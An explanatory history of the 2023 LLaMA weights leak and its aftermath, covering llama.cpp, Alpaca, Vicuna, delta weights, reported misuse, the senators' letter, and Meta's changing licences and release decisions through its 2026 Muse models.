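Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, released the first important tool, *llama.cpp*, on 10 March 2023, eight days after the torrent appeared. He wrote in the instructions that the main goal was to run the model on a MacBook using 4-bit quantization. He said he had "hacked" the program together in an evening and had no idea if it worked correctly.

Gerganov's version of LLaMA's code was written in plain C and C++, needed no other software to run, and used a computer's ordinary processor instead of a graphics card. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* that Gerganov had already rewritten OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper in the same way.

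Meta had stored each weight in 16 bits, and llama.cpp reduced this to four. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so llama.cpp divided the weights into blocks of 32 and stored a separate scale for each block. Suppose a block's scale is 0.05 and one of its weights is 0.137. The nearest multiple of the scale is 0.15, which is off by 0.013. The program stores the whole number 3 and multiplies it by 0.05 whenever it needs the weight. Including the scales, each weight takes up about five bits.

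*Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*, the how-to that pointed readers to the torrent, describes shrinking the 7B file from 13 GB to 3.9 GB. The 7B model could still continue a sentence about the first man on the moon, giving Neil Armstrong's age correctly, and write some working Python code. But when asked for punning names for a coffee shop run by otters, it suggested "The Duck and the Truck Café", and the 13B model's list of beaver puns soon became the word "Beaver" repeated.

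People quickly got LLaMA working on Windows, a Pixel 6 phone and, very slowly, a credit-card-sized Raspberry Pi computer, according to an Ars Technica account quoted in Slashdot's *You Can Now Run a GPT-3 Level AI Model On Your Laptop*. Days earlier, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI had told The Verge that computing power would be the main constraint on using LLaMA. She was right about the largest model, which still takes up about 41 GB at five bits per weight, but the smaller ones had become easy to run.

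llama.cpp contained no weights, so users had to bring their own. An approved researcher could use it without touching a leaked copy. Most hobbyists could not, and without the leak the program would probably have had far fewer users and testers. Looking back years later, Willison wrote that it was "hard to overstate the impact" Gerganov had had on running models at home.

### Alpaca

The original LLaMA was awkward to use because it only continued text. Willison (2023) said its biggest weakness was the lack of instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to do what people ask. On 13 March, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) described a version of the 7B model that a Stanford group had trained to follow instructions.

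The group needed thousands of examples of instructions with good answers. They showed OpenAI's text-davinci-003 some of 175 examples written by people and asked it for more, which produced 52,000 instructions and answers for less than $500. They then trained LLaMA on these examples for three hours using eight A100 processors, which cost less than $100. This took 24 processor-hours, compared with the 82,432 Meta had used to train the 7B model.

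Five of the student authors compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. The result was striking for a model that could fit on a laptop, but the test was small. With 179 comparisons, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so one model could have been moderately better. The test also included no follow-up questions, and the judges had built Alpaca themselves. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the evaluation was limited and that Alpaca often made things up. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which had lost that status in 1974.

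Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of the group's professors, thought much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). The cost figures support this, because spending $600 on a model that had not already learned from a trillion tokens of text could not have produced the same result.

On 6 March, Shawn Presser predicted that people would have their own ChatGPT on a laptop within two years at most. Stanford's Alpaca, released a week later, was a large step in that direction. Presser had expected someone to copy OpenAI's technique for ChatGPT, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The Stanford group got surprisingly far with a simpler method, training on examples alone.

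The group released Alpaca as a public online demo, with a filter for harmful content and a watermark, a statistical pattern hidden in the model's text. They soon closed the demo because of hosting costs and the "inadequacies" of the filter. But they had also published the training data and the recipe, so others could make their own version without either safeguard. Taori and colleagues had foreseen this and judged that the benefits to research outweighed the risk. By early April, an independent project called Alpaca-LoRA had a demo online, and its developers reported that their model could run on a Raspberry Pi with 4 GB of memory, a computer that cost $55 according to The Stanford Daily.

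### Vicuna

LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) followed on 30 March. The team, mostly students at Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, UC San Diego and a university in Abu Dhabi, started from the 13B model and trained it on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on the website ShareGPT. This taught the model to handle follow-up questions and longer exchanges than Alpaca could. Training took a day on eight A100s. The team cut the cost from around $1,000 to $300 by renting spare cloud capacity, which is cheaper because the provider can take it back at any time.

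To test Vicuna, LMSYS wrote 80 questions with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4, then used GPT-4 to compare pairs of answers and score each answer out of ten. Vicuna scored 638 in total and ChatGPT scored 693, the source of the widely repeated claim that Vicuna had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. GPT-4 rated Vicuna above both the original LLaMA and Alpaca on more than 90% of the questions.

The 90% figure deserves little weight. GPT-4 gave Vicuna a total of 638 when scoring it beside ChatGPT but 704 beside Alpaca, so the scores depended heavily on the opponent. GPT-4 was also poor at judging mathematics and code, two of Vicuna's weak points. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The result is better evidence that Vicuna improved on LLaMA and Alpaca than that it came close to ChatGPT.

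### Publishing the difference

Both teams wanted to share their models, but each model was a modified copy of LLaMA, and Meta's licence did not let them distribute such copies. They published delta weights instead, which they calculated by subtracting each original LLaMA weight from the corresponding weight in the new model.

| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaMA | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
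| Published difference | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Rebuilt chatbot | 0.52 | −0.25 | 0.10 |

Anyone with LLaMA can add the first two rows to get the third. The middle row alone isn't enough, because a difference of 0.02 could apply to any original weight. Delta weights don't save any space, since there is one difference for every weight.

The Vicuna team released its weights as differences from LLaMA's "to comply with the LLaMA model license", according to the notes for its software, FastChat. The Stanford group had asked Meta for guidance about releasing Alpaca's weights, though it is unclear whether Meta ever gave any. On 13 April, a month after announcing Alpaca, the group posted Tatsu Lab's *alpaca-7b-wdiff* (2023). The first step in the instructions, Tatsu Lab's *Stanford Alpaca-7B*, was to convert "Meta's released weights" into a suitable format.

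By releasing delta weights, the teams avoided handing out LLaMA itself, but people without Meta's approval could still use the chatbots by adding the deltas to a leaked copy, which worked equally well. The main obstacle was memory. FastChat's standard command for rebuilding the 13B model needed about 60 GB, though a slower option worked on computers with 16 GB.

Other people soon removed even that obstacle. On 3 April, four days after Vicuna's release, anon8231489123 (2023) posted a complete, compressed copy, *vicuna-13b-GPTQ-4bit-128g*, on Hugging Face. In *What is the source, not anon8231489123_vicuna-13b-GPTQ-4bit-128g?*, ai2p asked where another copy came from, and someone replied that they had merged the delta weights "on my own system".

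The Vicuna team doesn't seem to have minded that an anonymous uploader had published a complete copy of its model. The team itself had published only the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's, "to comply" with Meta's licence. After it released an improved version on 12 April, a user named lmzheng asked the uploader in *New weights of Vicuna (v1.1) are available* to update the complete copy. The username suggests that this was Lianmin Zheng, one of Vicuna's creators.

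On 22 June the team dropped the precaution and published complete versions of Vicuna in three sizes, all still based on the first LLaMA. Meta had not yet released Llama 2. The team may have noticed that complete copies of LLaMA itself had been on Hugging Face for months. Meta's licence had influenced the researchers' behaviour for about twelve weeks, which is more than Meta's takedown notices achieved with most anonymous uploaders, but it had little effect on who could use Vicuna.

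### Who needed the leak?

Neither team explained in its announcement how it had obtained LLaMA, but both probably had Meta's approval. They were university researchers, a group Meta had invited to apply, and the Stanford team thanked Meta and asked for its advice, which it would have been unlikely to do if it had used a leaked copy. Alpaca took less than two months, according to The Stanford Daily, and only the last 17 days came after Meta announced LLaMA. An approved applicant could have obtained the weights and finished the model in those 17 days.

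Alpaca and Vicuna would probably have existed without the leak, but with a much smaller audience. Only approved researchers could have used the delta weights, and anon8231489123 might not have had the LLaMA weights to add them to. Even so, any approved user could have rebuilt Vicuna and leaked it, just as somebody had leaked LLaMA.

The people who depended on the leak were hobbyists whom Meta had not approved for access. They tested llama.cpp on different machines, compressed the models and fine-tuned them for their own purposes. Their public work is hard to separate from that of the universities, because they used the universities' methods and most people ran the universities' models with the hobbyists' software.

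### Copying the recipe

Developers could also avoid Meta's licence by training a replacement from scratch. On 17 April 2023, the company Together launched RedPajama, a project to recreate LLaMA's training data and let anyone download it, according to the May 2023 version of Wikipedia's LLaMA article. Meta had published the sources and proportions of its training text, so Together could collect similar material. Together's version had about 1.2 trillion tokens, compared with the 1.4 trillion Meta used for its larger models.

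Training a model on RedPajama's dataset still cost money. OpenLLaMA used the data to train a model at LLaMA's 7B size. In a description carried by SourceForge, a software directory, its developers call it a "permissively licensed open source reproduction". Meta's training run for the same size would have cost about $165,000 at the A100 rental price of $2 an hour. OpenLLaMA's developers may not have paid that much, but reproducing LLaMA clearly cost much more than fine-tuning it.

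OpenLLaMA followed the description in Meta's paper and did not need the leaked weights. Businesses could use it without worrying about the ban on commercial use, and it worked in software written for LLaMA. However, it could not replace LLaMA when rebuilding Vicuna. It had the same design but different weights, so adding Vicuna's delta weights to them would have produced nonsense.

RedPajama and OpenLLaMA also show that even if Meta had deleted every leaked copy in March, people could still have trained a similar model within months, because the LLaMA paper described how.

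### What people predicted

The predictions ranged from widespread fraud to a thousandfold net benefit. The March predictions come from The Verge and from the interview that Presser posted as shawwn. In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and senior Republican of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg with their concerns. Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, responded in VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*.

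| Who | When (2023) | What they expected |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Ladish, cybersecurity researcher | Early March | "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts" |
| Shawn Presser | 6 March | Gains at least 10 times as large as the harms, perhaps 1,000 times |
| Blumenthal and Hawley | 6 June | Misuse for spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment |
| Christopher Manning | June | Some disinformation or spam, but no "unacceptable risk" |

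Ladish thought that openly releasing such models was "a terrible idea". Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two researchers whom The Verge also quoted, were sceptical of warnings like this. They wrote that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time, but there didn't seem to be any documented cases. Their narrow definition of "malicious" excluded students cheating and websites filling up with AI-written junk, both of which were already common.

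Presser was optimistic because he thought criminals usually lack the talent, dedication and time to use a language model well. But he described one way it could go badly wrong. A scammer could connect a model to a telephone and have it call elderly people all day to trick them out of their bank details, without having to spend time on the calls himself. This is a good objection to Presser's own argument, since criminals would need much less talent and time if others had made the software easy to use.

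### The senators' letter

Blumenthal and Hawley accepted that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few large companies from dominating AI, but they objected to how Meta had handled LLaMA. They wrote that Meta "should have known" the weights would spread widely, that it seemed to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk, and that it had done little to stop the model from helping with crimes.

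To illustrate this, they described a request to write a note from somebody's son asking for money to get out of a difficult situation. ChatGPT refused, and LLaMA wrote the note. They also reported that LLaMA gave answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. The comparison is accurate but slightly misleading, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests, while LLaMA was a base model. Meta could have added similar training before releasing LLaMA, but people with the weights could then have trained the refusals away with some effort.

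The senators were less justified in writing that Meta appeared "not to have even considered" the ethics of public release in its paper and model card, since Meta had included warnings about misuse in the model card. Their criticism is more accurate if they meant a leak, which Meta seems not to have discussed in either document.

They gave two examples of what had already happened. People had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford had taken down its Alpaca demo. The second is a poor example of the dangers of a leak, because Alpaca's creators ran the demo themselves, probably with approved access, and could switch it off when they were unhappy with it.

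The letter contained nine questions, to be answered by 15 June. Blumenthal and Hawley asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had assessed the chance of a leak beforehand. They asked what Meta had done since to track and limit the spread of LLaMA, and requested copies of any DMCA notices. They also asked when Meta would consider a model too capable to release, and whether it had trained LLaMA on its customers' data.

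They also asked if Meta had considered letting researchers use the model on its own servers. This would almost certainly have prevented the leak, since nobody outside Meta would have received the files. Researchers could not have inspected the weights or modified the model freely, though Meta could have offered some of that access in a controlled environment.

No written reply from Meta to the senators appears to be public. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but told Meta's staff that week that the company remained committed to "an open science-based approach". Later in June, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* described the company as continuing with open AI. Meta showed no outward sign of becoming more cautious in response to the senators.

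Several people who spoke to VentureBeat thought the letter was unfair. Manning argued that withholding LLaMA would have changed little, because a research institute backed by the United Arab Emirates government had since released Falcon, a better model with 40 billion parameters. He preferred regulating how people use the technology. Vipul Ved Prakash, the head of Together, said that spammers had much cheaper ways to write messages. Prakash had helped build a widely used anti-spam system, but his company also made open models and stood to lose from restrictions on them.

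His argument works well for ordinary spam, where a criminal sends the same text to a million people. It is less convincing for the personalised messages Ladish had in mind, which mention the victim's employer or friends. Those are slow to write by hand, but a model on the criminal's own computer can produce them, and no company can cut off the criminal's access to it.

### Spam and fraud

There is little evidence on whether criminals used the leaked LLaMA for spam or phishing. Three months after the leak, Blumenthal and Hawley still wrote that it was "easy to imagine" spammers adopting it, and none of their examples was a fraud case. They would have had good reason to include one if they had known of it.

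The lack of cases in the letter is only weak evidence that nobody was misusing LLaMA. OpenAI may report criminals who use ChatGPT, but nobody monitors a model running on a private computer. Nor can people tell from a phishing email which program wrote it, so victims and investigators could have come across LLaMA's output many times without knowing.

Even a confirmed case would not show that the leak had caused the crime. The senators pointed out that people had already misused ChatGPT to produce malware, phishing campaigns and financial fraud, although OpenAI controlled it. A criminal would have needed LLaMA only if ChatGPT refused or they were worried about being watched. The Tinder users probably didn't need LLaMA, since a hosted chatbot could have written most of their messages.

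### Sexual role-play

Sexual chatbots are the clearest case of people using LLaMA in ways that hosted services tried to prevent. In June 2023, the Washington Post reported on Allie, a chatbot that somebody had built on LLaMA for sexual conversations and given the persona of an 18-year-old woman. According to an extract in Genetic Literacy Project's *Allie the chatbot lover*, these conversations sometimes included graphic fantasies of rape and abuse. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 578* lists this as alleged exploitation of LLaMA for violent and explicit content. The connection to the leak is plausible because the torrent first appeared in a role-play thread on 4chan.

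Allie's creator needed a model that no company could filter or shut down, which ruled out ChatGPT but left alternatives to LLaMA. EleutherAI had already released a 20-billion-parameter model for anyone to download, and Falcon was available by June. LLaMA was better than EleutherAI's model and arrived before Falcon, so the leak probably made such chatbots more convincing and available a few months earlier.

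How much harm they did is disputed. Allie described imaginary events to adults who had sought them out, and some people would see that as no worse than violent fiction. Role-play about children is more serious. Fortune found that the most popular scenarios on Chub, a site with thousands of chatbot characters, involved text-based child pornography. The site's founder, who goes by Lore, said the open release of Llama had set off a "gold-rush". But Lore may have meant one of Meta's later models, which anyone could download legally, so Chub is not good evidence about the leak.

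### ChatBIT

The most politically sensitive case is ChatBIT. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built it by fine-tuning a Llama model with 13 billion parameters to answer military questions and to gather and process intelligence. Meta responded that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised.

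The first LLaMA and Llama 2 both include a 13B model, so the size alone doesn't show which one ChatBIT was built on. If the researchers used the first LLaMA, they very likely relied on a leaked copy or something derived from one, because Meta would hardly have approved an application from a Chinese military institute. Llama 2 was openly available to download, so if they used that, the leak had nothing to do with ChatBIT.

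The researchers had alternatives in either case, since Chinese companies such as Alibaba were publishing capable models of their own by 2024. They also described a research project, which does not show that the army relied on ChatBIT for anything. The case matters more as evidence about the terms of Meta's licences, which banned military use, than about damage from the leak.

### The benefits

The gains are easier to document than the harms, because people who build useful things tend to publish them. In *Meta has its own ideas about AI regulation*, Oremus and Nix (2023) mentioned their newspaper's finding that people were using LLaMA for everything from drug discovery to sexual chatbots. Alpaca and Vicuna showed researchers that a small team could turn a raw model into a fairly good assistant for less than the price of a laptop. Home users could run a chatbot offline and keep their conversations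 private.

Some of this resulted from Meta's decision to share LLaMA with researchers and would have happened without the leak. Manning's point about Falcon applies here too. If a comparable model was going to appear within three months anyway, the leak accounts for the head start, not for everything people later did on their own computers. Three months was still a long time in 2023, and llama.cpp and much of the software around it took shape in that period.

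Presser's ratio of at least ten to one can't be checked, because nobody has counted the phishing emails or put a value on a private chatbot. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, told Oremus and Nix in July 2023 that the company "obviously" had not meant the whole model to become public. But he thought the experiments prompted by the leak should give people confidence in "open innovation".

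## Why did Meta turn to open release, and how open has it been since?

Meta first let the general public download its best language model on 18 July 2023, four and a half months after LLaMA leaked. The leak probably made the decision easier, but Meta also had business reasons for openness that predated LLaMA. Its leaders' best-known statements don't show that, without the leak, Meta would have limited the next model to approved researchers. Meta has been less consistently open recently. In April 2026 it withheld the weights of a new flagship model, Muse Spark. Six months later it published the weights of an updated version but kept a stronger model closed.

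### What people could download

| Release | Who could download the weights | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, February 2023 | Researchers Meta approved | Non-commercial research only, no passing on |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Anyone who accepted the licence | Commercial use allowed, but the largest companies needed Meta's permission; no using the output to improve other language models |
| Llama 3, April 2024 | Anyone who accepted the licence | As for Llama 2, plus a "Built with Meta Llama 3" label |
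| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Anyone who accepted the licence | Output could be used to train other models if their names began with "Llama" |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | People and companies based outside the EU | As for Llama 3.1 |
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | Nobody | Available through Meta's products and a private preview |
| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Anyone | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence |
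| Muse Wonder, October 2026 | Nobody | Closed |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Anyone who accepts the licence | Larger hosting companies need a separate agreement; no military or critical infrastructure use |

Meta widened access considerably with Llama 2 in July 2023, making the weights available to people who weren't researchers and letting them build products with them. It kept the application form and the emailed download links, but the links now expired after 24 hours or a certain number of downloads. The link that leaked earlier that year had worked for at least a day and a half. Meta also had much less to protect by July, because anyone who downloaded Llama 2 was allowed to pass it on.

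The later Llama releases differed mostly in size and license terms. The largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters, about six times as many as the largest LLaMA, and somebody leaked it shortly before its release. In September 2024, with Llama 3.2, Meta began excluding Europeans from the license for its multimodal models, which process images as well as text. Both Llama 4 models that Meta released were multimodal, so the exclusion covered both.

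Meta explained in its FAQ on the exclusion that someone living in the EU could use the models at work if their employer was based elsewhere, but not for their own purposes. They could still use products that others had built with the models.

### The Llama licence

Meta called its new terms a "community license". The Llama 3.2 version gives people a free, worldwide right to use, copy, distribute and modify the model. Anyone who passes the model on must include a copy of the agreement and display the words "Built with Llama". The license also bans certain uses, including weapons, fraud and running critical infrastructure.

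The community licence filled several gaps in the one Meta had used for LLaMA. From Llama 2 onwards, Meta defined the licensed material to include "trained model weights", which the old agreement had left out. It also stated that anyone who uses or distributes any part of the model accepts the terms, even without clicking "I Accept". Meta was trying to bind people who get their copy from a stranger, as almost everyone did after the leak, though courts might not enforce this.

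Meta could end LLaMA's licence at any time, but it can end the community licence only if the user breaks the terms. The user must then stop using the model and delete it, which LLaMA's licence had not required. A user who sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property also loses the licence.

The duty to delete gives Meta a clearer claim against a company that openly breaks the terms. It does little about private copies, because Meta cannot check what is on people's hard drives, and a user who has ignored the other terms may ignore this one too. The user may also have already lawfully given copies to other people, whose licences continue.

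Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, which Meta could refuse. Meta counted users in the month before each version came out, so a start-up that grew past the limit later could keep using that version. The rule therefore affected only a few companies, mainly Meta's direct competitors.

Meta has also changed the terms for particular users. The ban on military use applied to everyone until November 2024, when Meta made an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors. Meta announced the exception a few days after Reuters reported on ChatBIT.

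### Is Llama open source?

Meta has called the Llama models open source since Llama 2. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term, rejected the description within days of that release. Under its definition, a licence may not discriminate against any person or group, or stop people using the software in a particular field. The 700-million-user rule and the later exclusion of Europeans break the first condition, and the list of banned uses breaks the second.

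Critics also object that Meta has not released Llama's training data. People with an ordinary program's source code can see how it works and rebuild it, but people with Llama's weights can run and modify the model without being able to rebuild it. Meta also became less open about the data when it made the weights public. RedPajama had imitated LLaMA's training data, but Meta described the data for Llama 2 and its successors in too little detail for anyone to do the same.

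Llama is more accurately described as "open weights" than as open source, because Meta restricts who may use it and for what. Meta argues that definitions written for software do not fit AI models well, and that nobody has agreed on a replacement. It has a point, since weights are not source code, but the same restrictions would also keep ordinary software from counting as open source.

### Did the leak cause the change?

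The leak came before Llama 2 and could have influenced Meta's decision to release that model openly, by showing how much outsiders would do with the weights at no cost to the company. The timing alone does not establish that the leak caused the release. In an internal memo that became public in May 2023, Google engineer Luke Sernau argued that Meta was the clear winner from the leak because it had "garnered an entire planet's worth of free labor".

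Sernau was guessing about a competitor, but Nick Clegg said something similar on Meta's behalf that July. He told the Washington Post that the experiments after the leak should give people confidence in open innovation. Of the well-known statements, this comes closest to linking the leak to the new policy. But Clegg was defending the policy in public, and the leak's apparently mild consequences were a convenient argument for it whether or not they had changed anyone's mind at Meta.

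Zuckerberg mostly gave business reasons. On an investor call in April 2023, he said most companies training large language models had business models that led them to keep their work closed. Meta did not sell access to its models, and he thought the company would benefit if the rest of the industry adopted and improved its tools. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the New York Times in May that "the platform that will win will be the open one".

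Zuckerberg made the same case at greater length in an essay published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and said he didn't want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. He also compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that overtook its commercial rivals on servers. Keeping American models closed would not keep them from China, he argued, because "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy". He was writing about espionage by foreign governments and did not present LLaMA as an example, though the passage sounds like a lesson from the 2023 leak.

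These business arguments are older than the leak. Meta released PyTorch, its software for building neural networks, in 2017, and much of the industry adopted it. In 2022 it let anyone download most sizes of its language model OPT, although it allowed only non-commercial research and made people apply for the largest. LLaMA's restricted release was therefore partly a retreat from Meta's earlier practice, and the worries of Meta's lawyers help explain why. Llama 2 restored public downloads and, more unusually, allowed commercial use.

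The leak can't explain why Meta built another model, because Meta began training Llama 2 in January 2023, before it had announced LLaMA. The leak could still have affected the licence, which Meta could choose at any point before the release.

Meta also faced pressure from competitors. By June 2023, businesses could freely use Falcon, a model from the United Arab Emirates. If Meta had kept its ban on commercial use, companies might have built their products on Falcon instead. That pressure would have existed without the leak, but the leak had given Meta an advantage worth defending. Hobbyists had already written software for LLaMA's design, and much of it could work with Llama 2.

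Internal messages made public in the authors' copyright case against Meta also concern competition. In October 2023, Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI work, told a colleague that their goal "needs to be GPT-4", OpenAI's best model at the time. This helps explain Meta's spending on Llama 3, but it isn't evidence about the decision to open Llama 2, which came months earlier.

The leak probably helped the people at Meta who already wanted to publish the weights. It gave them examples of useful work by outsiders and weakened the argument that a public release would quickly lead to disaster. This evidence doesn't show how much difference the leak made. An internal paper from the spring of 2023 comparing possible licences for Llama 2 would be much better evidence than anything Meta's leaders told investors or reporters.

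Later accounts tend to leave out Meta's shift to open release. In August 2026, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta had launched "the open-weight Llama family of models in February 2023", but that month Meta restricted LLaMA to approved researchers. The mistake is easy to make because the leak and Llama 2 had made the restrictions irrelevant within five months.

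### Why Meta closed Muse Spark

Zuckerberg had never promised to publish everything. In an April 2024 interview he said that Meta would stop if a model's abilities changed in a way that made openness irresponsible, and in July 2025 he wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

By then Meta had another reason to reconsider. Llama 4 had disappointed many developers, and Zuckerberg had set up a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, former head of the data company Scale AI. The division's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama.

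Meta used Muse Spark in its own apps and offered outside access only to selected partners, in a private preview. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made the model even more proprietary than those of Meta's rivals, which sold access to the public. Meta had given researchers the weights of LLaMA a little over three years earlier, but most of them had no way to build on its newest model.

Wang explained the decision to Bloomberg in May. According to a summary by Particle News, he said Meta's open approach no longer suited its most advanced models and that early training of Muse Spark had revealed elevated risks, including biological ones. If a model can help somebody make a biological weapon, publishing its weights is much riskier than offering it only online.

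Meta also had a commercial reason, which Wang's explanation doesn't rule out. Muse Spark came fourth on a broad index of AI performance from the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Life After Llama*. Zuckerberg had argued for openness on the grounds that Meta did not sell access to models. That made sense when Llama was behind its rivals and few people would have paid much for it. By 2026 Meta had a competitive model and wanted to sell AI products, and it had told investors that its capital spending for the year could reach $145 billion.

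However, Meta did not present the closure as permanent. On launch day, Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) reported that the company planned to release a version under an open-source licence, and Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include new open-source models. The later reopening was therefore less of a reversal than it looked, although Wang's remarks in May had made reopening seem less likely.

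### Why Meta opened it again

On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters. Meta had trained it by distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, in this case Muse Spark. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) called the model's makers "the OGs of open source LLMs". In 2023, Meta had asked Hugging Face to take down the leaked LLaMA weights.

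When Meta released Glimmer under the Apache 2.0 licence, it gave up trying to control what people did with the weights. People can use the model for any purpose, sell what they build and keep their changes private, as long as they preserve the legal notices. The licence's copyright permission is also irrevocable, whereas the much stricter Llama community licence gave Meta the right to make people delete the model if they broke the rules.

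The consultancy Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* argues that Meta chose the Apache licence to attract computer makers and software companies, which avoid building products on models whose licences have conditions attached. But openness also has disadvantages for Meta. When people use a model through Meta's own service, Meta can collect their requests and learn where the model fails, which it can't do when they run a copy on a laptop. A competitor can also use Glimmer to train its own model.

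Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay with Glimmer and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, then Meta's most advanced model on the market. As Nolan reports, he argued that a few companies should not control powerful AI, and that the United States needed strong open models to compete with Chinese ones. He opposed restricting access to foreign models and instead wanted Washington to remove obstacles for American developers, including their disadvantages over training data.

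In 2023 he had talked to investors about Meta gaining from other people's improvements. Now he argued for openness on safety grounds as well. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2 on tap* quoted the philosophy as treating "balance of power as the foundation of safety". On this view, the greater danger is that one company or government has an AI system that nobody else can match.

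Zuckerberg's argument conflicts with Wang's in May. Giving more people a model that helps with biological weapons does not make the model safer, even if it spreads power more evenly. The two arguments are compatible only if Meta opens models that are useful but below some level of danger, which is roughly what it has done. Nolan also suggests more self-interested motives. Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and an open release could win back developers and political support.

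Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, connects the strategy to the EU's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some documentation rules. The exemption might have been a minor reason for releasing Glimmer under Apache 2.0. It explains the release of Muse Spark Open less well, because models that pose a "systemic risk" don't qualify, and the European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that, like Muse Spark Open's, require some companies to negotiate separate commercial terms.

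Meta did not commit to opening every new version. It released Muse Spark 1.3 in early September and would not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). By the time Meta kept its promise about version 1.2, it already had newer models.

### Muse Spark Open

Meta released the promised weights on 15 October and announced them in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them for each token, so it runs faster than its size suggests. At two bytes per weight, the files would be about 1.6 terabytes, seven times as much as all four LLaMA models together. Meta ran the model on two Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them, so it must have compressed the weights to roughly one byte each or less.

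The announcement also shows that Meta had come to depend on people who once worked around its restrictions. It lists llama.cpp as software that supports the model, and Together AI, which had started RedPajama, is one of the companies hosting the model.

Meta wrote its own licence for Muse Spark Open instead of using Apache 2.0. Its announcement described the "limited commercial terms" only as allowing many developers to use the model for free. Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that developers pay nothing to adapt the model or include it in their own software, but that a company selling access to it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months.

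Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, gives a different threshold of $20 million a month across a company's whole business. A hosting company with $5 million a month in revenue would need Meta's agreement under Riley's version but not under Lambert's. Meta's announcement doesn't state the threshold. Riley's version is more specific about which businesses the rule covers, and the licence for Kimi K2, a Chinese model, had a $20 million monthly threshold, so Lambert may have confused the two licences, though this is only a guess.

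Either threshold would affect much smaller companies than Llama's 700-million-user rule did. With Llama, Meta mainly wanted to keep other very large companies from benefiting from its weights. The Muse licence looks more like an attempt to earn money from companies that rent out the model. Lambert writes that other developers of open models are using similar terms to get a share of the revenue from such rentals.

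Lambert, who studies open models, also criticises Meta for making users accept a list of permitted and banned uses, which he says makes the model "extremely not open-source". He says the restrictions also cover the model's output, so it is unclear whether people can safely train other models on that output. Meta had explicitly allowed this with Llama 3.1. He expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. He says almost nobody complied with Llama's labelling rule, though Meta sent a legal notice to the Heretic project in 2026 over its modified Llama models.

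Before publishing the weights, Meta gave the model extra safety training, because people would be running it without the filters on Meta's own services. It said that the model met the release thresholds in its safety framework and promised a full evaluation report later. Five months earlier, Wang had described an older version of the model as too risky to open. The extra training may have reduced the risk enough, or Meta may have decided that the first warnings were too cautious. But tests of the published version are weak evidence of what a modified copy could do.

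Withholding Muse Spark Open would also have had a limited effect. Chinese developers had already published models that were better at coding. Kimi K3, for example, scored 85 on a test of programming tasks, compared with 76.4 for Muse Spark Open. Anyone who wanted a capable model without a company's supervision already had several to choose from. Wang told Bloomberg that he expected Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open too, and that he considered foreign adoption a good thing.

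Three days before Muse Spark Open, Meta had released its strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, but it kept them closed. Wang said that, for security and performance reasons, Meta generally did not open its most advanced technology. Kitson contrasts this with Zuckerberg's recent suggestion that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret.

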